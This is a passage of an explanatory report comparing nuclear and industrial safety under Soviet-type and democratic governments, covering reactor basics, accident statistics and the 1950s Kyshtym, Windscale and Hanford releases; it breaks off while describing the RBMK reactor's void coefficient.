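# Industrial and nuclear safety in Soviet-type and democratic states

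## The question and the concepts needed to compare safety records

Industrial safety means preventing explosions, fires and poisonous or radioactive releases, and limiting the harm when prevention fails. In the Soviet Union and its allies, a single party ran the reactors, chemical plants and rocket programmes and controlled the newspapers. The United States, Britain, France and Japan used many of the same technologies under elected governments, often through private firms, with a press that could publish its findings. Both groups had disasters. The most famous is the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, but three reactors also melted down at Fukushima, in democratic Japan, in 2011.

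The question is whether rulers who depend on a few supporters invest less in preventing rare technological disasters than democratic governments do. Much of the difficulty is that such disasters are rare. A government that lets food run short hears about it within days, but one that builds a reactor without a containment building saves money immediately and may well be out of office before anyone is harmed.

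In this report, a Soviet-type state is a one-party state that owns or directs heavy industry and controls the press. The term covers the Soviet Union, its allies and the People's Republic of China, though China's economy has changed a great deal. A democracy is a state whose adult citizens can remove the government in contested elections, and whose journalists and courts can investigate it.

Two further terms come from *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002). The selectorate is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group within it whose support keeps the leader in power. In the usual reading, given in University of Chicago lecture slides (2023), a democracy's selectorate is its adult citizens and its winning coalition is a majority or plurality of voters.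 In a party autocracy, the selectorate is the party's members and the winning coalition is its central committee. These groups are harder to identify in real autocracies. For example, it is hard to say whether Leonid Brezhnev needed the support of the whole Central Committee, the much smaller Politburo, or a handful of ministers and generals. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, casts doubt on both concepts wherever formal rules for replacing leaders are missing or do not matter.

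### Three explanations, and what would count for each

The first possible explanation for differences in safety records is rulers' incentives. Leaders stay in power by providing private goods, which go only to their supporters, and public goods, which reach everyone. Safety is mostly a public good, since a safe reactor protects the people downwind whether or not they support the leader. When a leader depends on a small coalition of supporters, rewarding them directly costs less than protecting the whole population.

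If incentives are the cause, the archives should contain cases where autocratic officials knew of a danger and could afford a remedy but spent the money on output or favours, while a democracy with the same information paid for the remedy. An autocracy that became much safer while its coalition stayed small would count against this explanation. So would an elected government that knew of a danger and did nothing, which is quite possible because voters rarely notice when a disaster has been prevented.

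When a state or a company keeps the account of an accident secret, the next crew can meet the same fault without warning. Engineers have learned much of what they know about reactor safety from accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) retells several examples from a presentation by the nuclear executive Jukka Laaksonen. After operators lost control of a small experimental reactor in Idaho, designers adopted the rule that a reactor producing power must tend to slow down as its power rises. The 1957 fire at Windscale in England helped to establish the principle of several barriers against a release of radioactive material. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to full control-room simulators for individual plants. In each case, people outside the plant found out what had gone wrong.

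The best evidence that secrecy contributed to an accident would therefore be a precursor, an earlier and smaller event that exposed the same weakness, which staff at one plant knew about and staff at a sister plant did not. Improvement under the same rulers after the reports began to circulate would also support this explanation. Repeated accidents after full disclosure would count against it. Secrecy also occurs in democracies, where governments classify weapons work and private firms conceal embarrassing information.

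The effects of incentives and secrecy are hard to separate, because a ruler who answers to few people can also hide more. The most useful fact to establish in each case is who knew about the danger. If a minister received a warning and did nothing, the main problem was his incentives, though sending the warning to more engineers might have helped a little. If he would have acted but the warning never left the plant, the problem was how information was passed on. A minister may also have been able to ignore a warning only because the public did not know about it. Both explanations then apply, and the documents will not show exactly how to divide the blame between them.

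The remaining explanation is that safety records differ because of factors not directly related to the regime. Poor countries have less to spend on inspectors and spare equipment. Weapons programmes accept risks that a power company would not, and deadlines push people to skip checks under any government. The age of the technology may matter most. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account, cites a 2010 OECD report that put the calculated frequency of a large radioactive release 1,600 times lower for the newest reactors than for the earliest ones as originally built. This is not a count of actual accidents, and there are good reasons to distrust the exact figure. But even a small part of such a difference would outweigh most effects of politics, so we can learn little about two governments by comparing one country's old reactors with the other's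 new ones.

Evidence for these other factors would be similar failures in Soviet-type and democratic states under similar conditions, such as at two rushed plutonium plants or in two launches with deadlines. The apparent advantage of democracies should also shrink when the plants compared have the same age, wealth and purpose. A more pessimistic version of this explanation is the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that major accidents are unavoidable in systems such as nuclear reactors. In *How safe is nuclear power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) interpret their accident statistics as support for Perrow's theory. If the theory fully explained severe accidents, their number would depend on how much the systems were operated, and the form of government would hardly matter.

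This list deliberately omits one common explanation for accidents, poor "safety culture". Engineers began to use this explanation after Chernobyl. INSAG, the group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on nuclear safety, introduced the term in 1986. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety the overriding priority, so that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". In INSAG's account, safety culture extends beyond the control room. Its national basis lies in legislation, and regulators need enough staff, money, powers and freedom from undue interference. Safety has to override production and project schedules where they conflict, and governments should try to keep commercial and political obstacles out of the international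 exchange of lessons.

The idea of safety culture describes well what a safe industry looks like, but it is less helpful for explaining why an industry is safe or unsafe. A weak safety culture may result from rulers who do not care, lessons that never reached the people who needed them, or pressure to meet a deadline, so the term mostly names what needs explaining. A government's claim to have a safety culture is also not enough to show that it has one. INSAG expected everybody in the business to answer "But this is what we do already", so it asked for tangible signs.

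### What happens inside a reactor

A nuclear reactor gets its heat from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, usually uranium. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, strikes a uranium atom and splits it. The split releases heat and more neutrons, some of which split further atoms in a chain reaction. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that they cause more fission. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power Reactors* explains that the moderator is usually ordinary water, but can also be heavy water (made with a heavier form of hydrogen) or graphite. A coolant, either a liquid or a gas, carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. In most power reactors, the same water serves as both moderator and coolant.

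Operators regulate the chain reaction with control rods, which contain a neutron-absorbing material such as boron or cadmium. Pushing the rods in slows the reaction, and pulling them out speeds it up. A scram is an emergency insertion of the rods that stops the reaction.

A reactor keeps producing heat after a scram because the highly radioactive fragments left by fission go on decaying whatever the operators do. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a training text, puts this heat at roughly 7% of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. After that it falls much more slowly and stays significant for weeks or even months. For a reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is 30 megawatts, and if the pumps have stopped, nothing carries it away. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) estimates that at Fukushima,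 unit 1 was still producing 92 megawatts just after its scram, and units 2 and 3 about 157 megawatts each.

If nothing removes that heat, the fuel gets hotter until it melts, which is called a meltdown or core melt. Power-reactor fuel cannot produce a nuclear explosion, because too little of its uranium is the easily split kind. The danger comes from the fragments. Two of them, iodine and caesium, turn to vapour far below the fuel's melting point and escape into the surrounding space once the metal tubes around the fuel fail.

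The amount of radioactive material that escapes in an accident depends on the barriers around the fuel. In a typical Western plant, the fuel is a solid ceramic sealed in metal tubes, which stand in a steel vessel with walls up to 30 centimetres thick. The vessel is surrounded by the containment, a reinforced concrete structure at least a metre thick. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, but the containment kept most of the radioactive material inside. The Fukushima reactors also had containments, but a good deal of radioactive material escaped. Containment bears more directly on incentives than any other equipment because it is expensive, adds nothing to output, and is needed only when the other protections have failed.

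### Becquerels, sieverts and the INES scale

Accident reports measure the amount of radioactive material in becquerels and the dose to a person in sieverts. One becquerel is only one atom decaying per second, so reports of large releases use multiples such as the terabecquerel (a million million becquerels) and the petabecquerel (a thousand terabecquerels), both listed in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's glossary. Doses in sieverts are weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the tissue it reaches. The WHO's *Ionizing radiation and health effects* (2023) states that radiation sickness begins at about 1 sievert and that studies of exposed populations find a significant rise in cancer above 100 millisieverts (0.1 sievert). Some studies of children who had CT scans suggest a rise between 50 and 100 millisieverts.

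A large release of radioactivity, measured in becquerels, can cause small doses, measured in sieverts, if the wind blows out to sea or the authorities move people early. The size of the release depends more on engineering than the doses do, because doses also depend on whether anyone told the people nearby.

Governments usually report an event's severity on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed in 1990. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, a leaflet by the two agencies, calls levels 1 to 3 incidents and levels 4 to 7 accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7, and Three Mile Island is rated 5.

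INES is a poor measure for comparing countries' safety performance, and the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* page warns against using the ratings that way. States rate events on their own territory, voluntarily, so a secretive government can keep its record short by not reporting events. The scale covers only civilian events, which leaves out the early plutonium plants. It also understates the differences among the worst accidents. Wheatley and colleagues calculated that for the levels to match the cost of the damage, Fukushima would need a rating between 10 and 11, above the scale's maximum of 7.

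### Why a few accidents prove little

Suppose that severe accidents happen independently and at random, at a steady rate of λ per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The chance that a country has no severe accidents in T reactor-years is then e^(−λT), from the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events.

If a country has accumulated 1,000 reactor-years and its true rate is one severe accident per 5,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is 0.2 and the chance of a clean record is e^(−0.2), or 82%. If its reactors were five times as dangerous, with one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of a clean record would still be e^(−1), or 37%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the safer rate only from 50% to 69% after learning of the clean record.

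An accident is only slightly more informative than the absence of one. The chance of at least one accident in those 1,000 reactor-years is 18% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher, so an accident favours the higher rate by about three and a half to one. This is some evidence, but too little to condemn a political system.

Real countries are in much the same position. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, added up reactor-years to the end of 2011. With those totals, the formula gives the following chances of a clean record for four of the countries on their list.

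| Country | Reactor-years to end of 2011 | Chance of no severe accident at 1 in 5,000 | Chance at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 125 | 98% | 88% |
| Russia | 947 | 83% | 39% |
| Japan | 1,559 | 73% | 21% |
| United States | 3,731 | 47% | 2% |

China's clean record up to 2011 was therefore almost worthless as evidence of safety, since even a rather dangerous programme of that size would probably have had a clean record too. At a rate of one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, a clean record becomes less than 5% likely only after about 3,000 reactor-years, and only the United States had that many. At one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, it takes about 15,000, roughly the whole world's experience at the time.

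Even data pooled from the whole world leave a wide range of possible accident rates. Rose and Sweeting counted four core melts in power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years, or one in about 3,700, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. They counted Fukushima's three melted reactors as one accident because a single tsunami caused all three. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted them separately and included some smaller meltdowns, which gave eight in 15,247 reactor-years, or one in about 1,900. If Fukushima is counted as one event, Raju's list has six entries, of which two, Chernobyl and a partial melt at Greifswald in East Germany, happened in Soviet-type states. Two events against four are too few for a statistical comparison of regimes, however many reactor-years each group had.

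Engineers' own estimates cannot reliably fill the gap. Engineers calculate the risk of a core melt by listing the chains of failures that could lead to one and multiplying the probabilities along each chain. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami knocked out twelve at once. Raju points out that if each had one chance in ten of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing twelve together would be about one in a hundred billion. The worldwide record also suggests that such estimates are too low. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a cautious design figure of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, which implies that the world should have had about one such event by then, but there had been three to five.

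Smaller incidents are far more common than severe accidents, and Raju suggests using them to estimate a country's rate of severe accidents. The method takes the world's rate and scales it by how many lesser incidents the country records compared with other countries. The arithmetic is sound, but the method depends on honest reporting, because a state that hides its minor incidents would appear safer than one that publishes them. Rose and Sweeting faced this problem with the United States, whose count of known accidents is more than three times what the other countries' rate would imply. They could not tell whether the United States had more accidents or was only better at reporting them.

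## Secret plutonium plants, 1945 to 1960: Kyshtym, Windscale and Hanford

The first large nuclear plants made plutonium for bombs. The United States built Hanford, in Washington state, during the Second World War. The Soviet Union began Mayak, near Kyshtym in the southern Urals, in 1946, and Britain followed with Windscale on the coast of north-west England. All three governments were in a hurry, kept the work secret and used graphite-moderated reactors. The programmes were therefore unusually similar in purpose, haste and technology, although the countries had different forms of government.

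Neutrons in a reactor turn some of the uranium fuel into plutonium, and workers then dissolve the used fuel in acid to separate the plutonium chemically. According to ACHRE, the presidential committee that in the 1990s investigated secret American radiation experiments, radioactive iodine bubbles out of the acid and goes up the chimney, while most of the other fission fragments stay in the liquid. Half of the iodine-131 decays every eight days, so letting the fuel stand for three months before dissolving it removes nearly all of it. The liquid stays dangerous for far longer and produces heat.

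### Mayak and the Techa river

About 40,000 prisoners built Mayak, according to *The causes and consequences of the nuclear disaster* (Ondrejcsik and Vass, 2025). The plant's employees lived in a closed city, Chelyabinsk-40, which appeared on no public map. At least 5,000 of them received more than 1 sievert in a year, and doctors documented nearly 2,000 cases of radiation sickness between 1948 and 1958.

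From 1949 the Mayak plant also poured liquid waste into the Techa, a small river. *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, a study of the riverside population, puts the total at 76 million cubic metres of waste containing about 100 petabecquerels, roughly 95% of it released between March 1950 and November 1951. About 30,000 people lived beside the river, and many of them drank from it. In 1951 a classified study found that 124,000 people had been seriously exposed. The plant then diverted its most radioactive waste to Lake Karachay, which has no outlet, and engineers later dammed the upper river. According to EBSCO's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste explosion*, a dairy farm near the Techa kept operating until 1959.

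Hanford also returned used cooling water from its reactors to a river, the Columbia. The Los Alamos report *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) gives the Columbia's average flow as 121,000 cubic feet a second, about a thousand times its estimate for the Techa, so geography explains some of the difference in harm. But the plants also made different choices about their most radioactive liquid. Hanford began building underground tanks for it in 1944, while Mayak dumped it into the Techa until its own study showed the effects.

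### How lost cooling led to an explosion

By 1953 Mayak also stored waste in tanks. Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, describe stainless-steel tanks of about 300 cubic metres, set in concrete-lined trenches some two kilometres from the plant. Radioactive decay heated the waste, as it heats reactor fuel after an emergency shutdown, so the store had water-cooled heat exchangers on its inner wall. The heat exchangers were designed in a way that made them impossible to repair.

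In 1956 one heat exchanger developed a fault and staff shut it off. The plant's specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would remain stable without cooling, and nobody tried to restore the cooling for more than a year. The water gradually evaporated and left dry salts, including sodium nitrate and sodium acetate. The acetate came from Mayak's method of separating plutonium, which Western plants never used.

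Together these salts make an explosive. When sodium nitrate gets hot enough it gives off oxygen, and the oxygen burns the acetate. With four units of nitrate to one of acetate, the most energetic mixture that Kabakchi and colleagues considered, the reaction in simplified form is:

CH₃COONa + 4 NaNO₃ → 2 CO₂ + 1½ H₂O + ½ Na₂O + 4 NaNO₂

While the tank held plenty of water, boiling carried heat away and kept the waste far below the temperature at which this reaction starts, but this cooling stopped once the tank was dry. Kabakchi and colleagues heated samples of about 100 milligrams and found that a mixture with 30% acetate reacted intensely at 385°C, after losing its water. A mixture with 10% acetate reacted slowly and released much less heat. They calculated that 30 tonnes of dried salts would explode with the force of 2.4 to 4.1 tonnes of TNT, enough to throw the contents a kilometre into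 the air. The waste at Mayak had reached about 350°C, slightly below the temperature at which the laboratory samples reacted. Kabakchi and colleagues attribute the explosion to a spark from a faulty measuring instrument.

The tank exploded at 4:20 in the afternoon on 29 September 1957 and threw off a concrete lid weighing 160 tonnes.

The cooling probably failed weeks before the explosion, though accounts differ. The waste's radioactivity implies a heat output of very roughly 80 kilowatts, enough to boil away about three tonnes of water a day, so a tank that held tens of tonnes would have taken weeks to dry out. The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2023), a chemical engineers' journal, also reports that the cooling system was out of order for a considerable time. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007) instead dates the failure to the day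 of the explosion.

If the 1956 date is right, the people who ran the tank knew that it had no cooling, and they relied on a bad calculation. None of these accounts describes a minister who heard of the danger and refused to pay for a repair, so the explosion itself is weak evidence that rulers' incentives were to blame. But the rulers did set the pace. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) describes Moscow demanding ever more bombs in ever less time, and that rush may explain why the tank was designed with a heat exchanger that nobody could repair.

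### The villages downwind

The tank held about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity. About 90% of this fell within five kilometres, and the wind carried the remaining 74 petabecquerels north-north-east over a strip about 300 kilometres long. About 270,000 people lived in the area with detectable contamination. The waste was about a year old, so its radioactive iodine had already decayed. Most of the fallout was fairly short-lived, and after two years the main danger was strontium-90, which behaves like calcium and collects in bone.

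The Mayak plant had no plan for a nuclear emergency, and its leaders were away in Moscow, at the circus, as Brown recounts in *The Kyshtym Explosion*. Even so, Mayak specialists measured the radiation as far as 105 kilometres away that night. The next day soldiers in protective suits told farmers to bury their crops, but nobody explained why, and whole families, including children, did the work with their bare hands.

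The evacuation went much more slowly:

| Time after the explosion | Settlements | People moved |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 14 days | Berdyanish, Satlykovo and Galikaeva | about 1,100 |
| about 250 days | seven more villages | 2,280 |
| 330 to 670 days | twelve more villages | about 8,300 |

Other counts are a little lower. Ondrejcsik and Vass report that only 600 people left in the first ten days, and the Norwegian authority gives a total of 10,700 over 22 months.

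Some of the delay came from ignorance that any government would have shared in 1957. Mayak had the region's only laboratory able to measure radioactivity in food, and no limit existed for strontium in the diet until Soviet officials approved a provisional one in May 1958. The Norwegian authority calls the food limits the first such limits in the world. Brown reports that officials had planned to resettle more villages but found rebuilding too expensive, so they bought up and destroyed the most contaminated produce instead. Secrecy weakened the measures they did take. Police guarded a closed zone from early 1958, but villagers kept using parts of it for grazing and hay, partly because they had no official information about the contamination.

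The closed city was better protected. Guards turned contaminated vehicles away at the gates, and after about 3,000 employees quit, managers spent 11 million roubles persuading residents that they were safe. Prisoners in barracks near the explosion stayed where they were. This pattern is to be expected if rulers protect the people they need, and it is better evidence for the incentives explanation than anything about the tank. However, plutonium workers were not formally part of the winning coalition. They were skilled workers whom the state could not easily replace, and a private company might well have protected them for the same reason.

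Ondrejcsik and Vass report that the most exposed villagers received an average of 520 millisieverts before they left. The average was 120 for all evacuees, just above the level at which studies find a significant rise in cancer, and 5 for the 260,000 people who stayed. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), an essay by the philosopher Daniel Little, cites a later Russian study of about 21,400 exposed people, which attributed 27 of their 1,426 solid cancers to the accident. That is far fewer than early rumours suggested, but it excludes most of the harm from contamination of the Techa River, which received more radioactivity from routine operation than the explosion spread beyond the site.

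### Windscale: a public accident with a secret report

On 10 October 1957, eleven days after the explosion at Mayak, a reactor at Windscale caught fire while operators were heating its graphite, a procedure called a Wigner release. Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of position, and the displaced atoms store energy. Heating the graphite from time to time was meant to let the atoms slip back and release this energy gently.

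The Windscale reactors had no containment. Fans blew air through the core and out of a tall chimney, so the filters at the top were the only barrier between burning fuel and the countryside. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on these filters, which were nicknamed "Cockcroft's follies". Filters trap dust far better than iodine vapour, and NEI Magazine describes two major releases that they failed to prevent, one drifting north-east and the other south-east across England towards the continent. The filters were still worth having, but Windscale shows that a democracy in a hurry could build a large reactor with very little between the fuel and the public, and that even this protection depended on one senior scientist's persistence.

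Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland, and young children get most of it from milk. Within days, Windscale's managers and the local head of the Milk Marketing Board had banned milk from 17 farms. The ban eventually covered 500 square kilometres, according to IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. A ban that large could not be kept secret, because every farmer affected had to know why he was discarding his milk.

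The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the plant, announced an inquiry under the physicist William Penney on 15 October. The committee interviewed 37 people at the site, examined 73 exhibits and reported on 26 October, according to *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, a reprint of its findings. On 8 November the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons that he wanted to give "the fullest possible information". Hansard (1957), the official record of debates, shows that he instead offered a White Paper with a "less technical version" of Penney's report. He did admit deficiencies in the Authority's organisation and accept that it would pay compensation.

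The full report stayed secret until January 1988. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a catalogue entry for a radio news item, summarises the files as showing that Macmillan had ordered the rewriting after warnings that the original would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. The same worry seems to have surfaced in the Commons, where Alfred Robens, a Labour MP, asked for reassurance that the power stations Britain was building could not have such an accident, and mentioned their value as exports. Another MP, Harold Davies, wanted a completely independent committee to investigate any future accident. Macmillan replied that nearly all the experts worked for the Authority in one way or another. He was right, and an inquiry at Mayak would have had the same difficulty finding independent experts.

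### Hanford and the Green Run

Hanford's largest releases came from routine production rather than accidents or experiments. ACHRE found that between 1944 and 1947 the plant put nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine (about 25 petabecquerels) into the air because it was dissolving fuel too soon in the rush for plutonium. In 1947 the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over, and its advisers judged that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". By 1949 longer cooling and better equipment had cut daily emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak. The public had not demanded the change because it did not know about the iodine. The reform came from inside a secret organisation whose own specialists had measured the problem, as did the diversion of waste from the Techa after 1951.

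The Air Force then asked for a large, deliberate release. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949, and American officials wanted to learn how to detect plutonium plants from their emissions. On the night of 2 to 3 December, Hanford dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that the shorter wait was meant to imitate Soviet practice, which the Americans presumed to be less careful. The fuel had cooled for about 80 days less than usual, which is ten half-lives of iodine-131, so it contained about a thousand times the usual amount of that isotope. The operators also left the scrubbers off, which normally removed about 90% of the iodine from the exhaust.

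This "Green Run" released about 7,800 curies of iodine (0.3 petabecquerels), roughly twice the predicted amount. The weather was unsuitable for the test, and the cloud stayed over the area for several days. Contamination on plants reached 400 times the limit that Hanford used to protect livestock, and iodine in animal thyroids reached up to 80 times the permitted concentration. Two of the officials responsible later disagreed about whether the contractor's staff or the Air Force had decided to go ahead. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk negligible but wrote that his safety staff would resist a repetition. Nobody warned the people downwind. Scientists did not yet know that iodine reached children mainly through milk, so the planners could not have judged the danger properly. ACHRE concluded that the health effects were quite limited.

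Other decisions at Hanford were quite similar to Mayak's. During the war General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, refused to allow a practice evacuation because it would break security. In 1946 a Hanford biologist posed as an agriculture official to measure iodine in farm animals without alarming their owners. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia might have to close to fishing. For many years the plant published neither figures nor a warning about the fish, because officials thought the figures might reveal how much plutonium Hanford was making and would be bad for public relations.

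The Green Run became public in 1986. By then references to it had turned up in other declassified papers, and citizens used the Freedom of Information Act to ask for more. The government released most of the test report in 1989. GAO later documented 12 other planned releases at American sites between 1948 and 1952, and in 1994 residents complained to ACHRE at a public hearing in Spokane.

### How Kyshtym became known

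Many people in the Urals saw the glow on the day of the explosion. The regional press suggested it was the northern lights, unusually far south. In April 1958 the Danish newspaper *Berlingske Tidende* reported a "catastrophic accident" in the Soviet Union but attributed it to weapons tests, and in 1959 an Austrian newspaper reported a serious accident at a Soviet atomic plant. Soran and Stillman list both reports, along with a 1962 review of nuclear incidents that mentioned an unconfirmed reactor accident. None of these reports had enough detail for anyone to check.

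The first account that scientists had to take seriously came in 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist exiled in Britain, wrote in *New Scientist* that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals. He supported the claim with published research by Soviet ecologists, who had written for years about radioactivity in lakes, plants and animals without saying where it came from. He worked out the location from the species they mentioned. Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, added that he had driven through the area in 1960. He recalled road signs telling drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres, and houses with only their chimneys left.

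Many Western experts did not believe reports of an explosion at Kyshtym. In *Science* in 1979, William Stratton and colleagues argued that a steam explosion was very improbable, because engineers can precisely predict the heat from waste and could make the cooling highly reliable. They also doubted that so large an event could stay hidden for twenty years. Little points out that, in their first argument, they wrongly assumed Soviet managers would make sure a tank stayed cool just because Soviet engineers knew how to cool it.

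At Oak Ridge, another American nuclear laboratory, John Trabalka and colleagues reviewed more than 150 Soviet papers and noticed that the contamination contained unusually little caesium relative to strontium. They inferred that the plant had extracted caesium from the waste beforehand, and proposed that damaged cooling had let nitrates react with organic material. Kabakchi and colleagues, who compared the Western hypotheses with the facts, judged that the Oak Ridge scenario and others like it were essentially right. Soran and Stillman, however, rejected the tank explosion in 1982 and blamed years of careless operation, possibly including an open waste pond. The site had indeed polluted its surroundings for years, but a tank had also exploded. The Department of Energy had requested their report, in which they noted that the allegations bore heavily on the American debate over nuclear waste.

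The Soviet authorities confirmed the accident in 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, and Soviet scientists published a technical description. Medvedev had been right about the cause, but later health studies do not support his account of hundreds of deaths.

It is less clear what the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) knew. Rabl writes that by 1960 informants and aerial photographs had given the agency a clear picture, and that it kept quiet to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford. But Kabakchi and colleagues state that Western intelligence services knew nothing of an accident on this scale. Rabl has the better case that the agency knew of the accident, since its documents later became public. If its picture was clear, however, it is hard to explain why a government laboratory got the cause wrong in 1982, unless the agency did not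 share its information. The motive is also Rabl's inference. Intelligence services ordinarily hide what they know to protect their informants, and both motives may have applied.

### Speed of protection and chances of exposure

| | Green Run, 1949 | Kyshtym, 1957 | Windscale, 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First protection for people nearby | none | crops buried from the next day, first evacuations after 7 to 14 days | milk ban within days |
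| Government acknowledged the event | 1986 | 1989 | within days |
| Main technical report or account public | 1989, with some passages withheld | 1989 | 1988 |

The dates in the last row are surprisingly close. The two elected governments were not open about their weapons plants in the 1950s. Like the Soviet government, they withheld the full story for at least thirty years, partly because they feared the public's reaction.

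Part of the Soviet response was as quick as the British one, with farmers burying their crops on soldiers' orders about as soon as British officials were stopping milk. The Soviet authorities also faced a harder task, because a milk ban for short-lived iodine lasts weeks, while strontium-90 made villages unfit to live in for decades. They did badly where the response depended on telling people the truth. If villagers had known why the hay was dangerous, they could have avoided it, and some might have left before officials found the money to move them.

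Britain told its farmers about the Windscale release, but the United States did not tell farmers near Hanford about the Green Run, so democracy alone cannot explain the milk ban. Outsiders were bound to notice the Windscale accident, and once they had, Macmillan had to answer questions in Parliament within a month. The Green Run left nothing to see, so similar American institutions had nothing to respond to. Outsiders later had ways to obtain American and British files, through information requests, hearings and Britain's thirty-year rule for opening government papers. Soviet citizens had no such route and had to wait for a leader who wanted disclosure. In the meantime, Hanford's engineers, who had 149 single-shell waste tanks by 1964, had no official account of how the Kyshtym tank had exploded.

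## Reactor design and containment in the Soviet Union and the West, 1954 to 1980

In 1954 a small reactor at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, became the first in the Soviet Union to supply electricity. Like the plutonium reactors at Mayak, it used graphite as a moderator. Soviet engineers built larger versions in Siberia and at Beloyarsk in the Urals. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, they designed a much bigger one, the RBMK, between 1964 and 1966. Its Russian initials stand for "high-power channel reactor". Energy Encyclopedia's *RBMK Type Reactor* traces the design to a reactor that made plutonium for weapons.

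The RBMK has a graphite stack seven metres high and almost twelve metres across instead of the usual steel vessel. Separate vertical tubes, called channels, run through the stack. Water enters each channel from below and boils as it passes the fuel, and the steam drives the turbines. The later units have 1,661 fuel channels, according to Malko's *The Chernobyl Reactor*. The other main Soviet type, the VVER, is a pressurised-water reactor with its fuel in a steel vessel, much like the most common Western kind.

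### Why the Soviet Union built the RBMK

The Soviet Union turned to nuclear power partly because most of its fuel was far from its consumers. Semenov wrote in *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union* (1983) that about 80% of the country's energy resources lay in the east, while 75% of its people and power consumers were in the European part. Moving fuel west took up about 40% of rail freight. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who in 1990 and 1991 led a Soviet inquiry into the accident, gave Nuclear Engineering International a further reason: nuclear power would free Siberian oil and gas for export.

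The VVER could not meet this demand quickly, because few Soviet factories could make its pressure vessel. The vessel also had to travel by rail, and V. A. Sidorenko wrote in *Soviet Atomic Energy Vol. 43, No. 5* (1977) that the vessel of the first VVER, a unit of only 210 megawatts, was already close to the largest that a train could carry. Existing factories could make the parts of an RBMK, and engineers could enlarge the reactor by adding channels. Operators could also change its fuel without shutting it down, which kept it running more of the time and let them vary how much plutonium it produced. Semenov put the average construction time at 3.84 years per reactor, though he got this figure by halving the 7.68 years that a pair took.

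In September 1966 the Soviet Council of Ministers approved a plan that included 8,000 megawatts of RBMKs, enough for eight reactors. The ministry in charge did not approve the technical design until October 1967, more than a year later. These dates come from the report of Steinberg's commission, which the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) reprints. That volume, usually called INSAG-7, is the main source on the reactor's defects.

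Planners for Chernobyl compared the RBMK with a gas-cooled reactor and a 1,000-megawatt VVER, and found that the RBMK had the worst engineering and economic prospects of the three. Its advantage was that the equipment was available, so the common explanation that the RBMK was chosen for its low cost does not fit this case. In September 1968 the two ministries responsible chose the gas-cooled reactor, but in June 1969 they switched to the RBMK. *Soviet Energy Technologies*, a Western study from about 1980, reports instead that the original plan was for VVERs. The commission had access to the ministries' decisions, so its account is probably the better one, but in both accounts the planners first wanted a different reactor.

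### A reactor that could speed up as its water boiled

The void coefficient of a reactor measures how its chain reaction responds when cooling water turns to steam. In a VVER, the water slows the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction. In an RBMK, graphite does most of the slowing, and the water mainly absorbs neutrons. If more water boils, it absorbs fewer neutrons and the reaction can speed up, which produces more heat and steam.

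How strongly an RBMK did this depended on the age of its fuel. Fresh fuel is so reactive that operators started a new core with absorber rods in 230 to 240 of the fuel channels. As the fuel burned, they replaced these absorbers with more fuel, and the void coefficient rose. The IAEA volume gives it as −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for each 1% of steam in a fresh core and +2.0 to +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ in normal long-term operation. Turning all the water to steam would therefore add a reactivity of 0.020 to 0.025. (Reactivity is the fractional surplus of neutrons from one generation to the next.)

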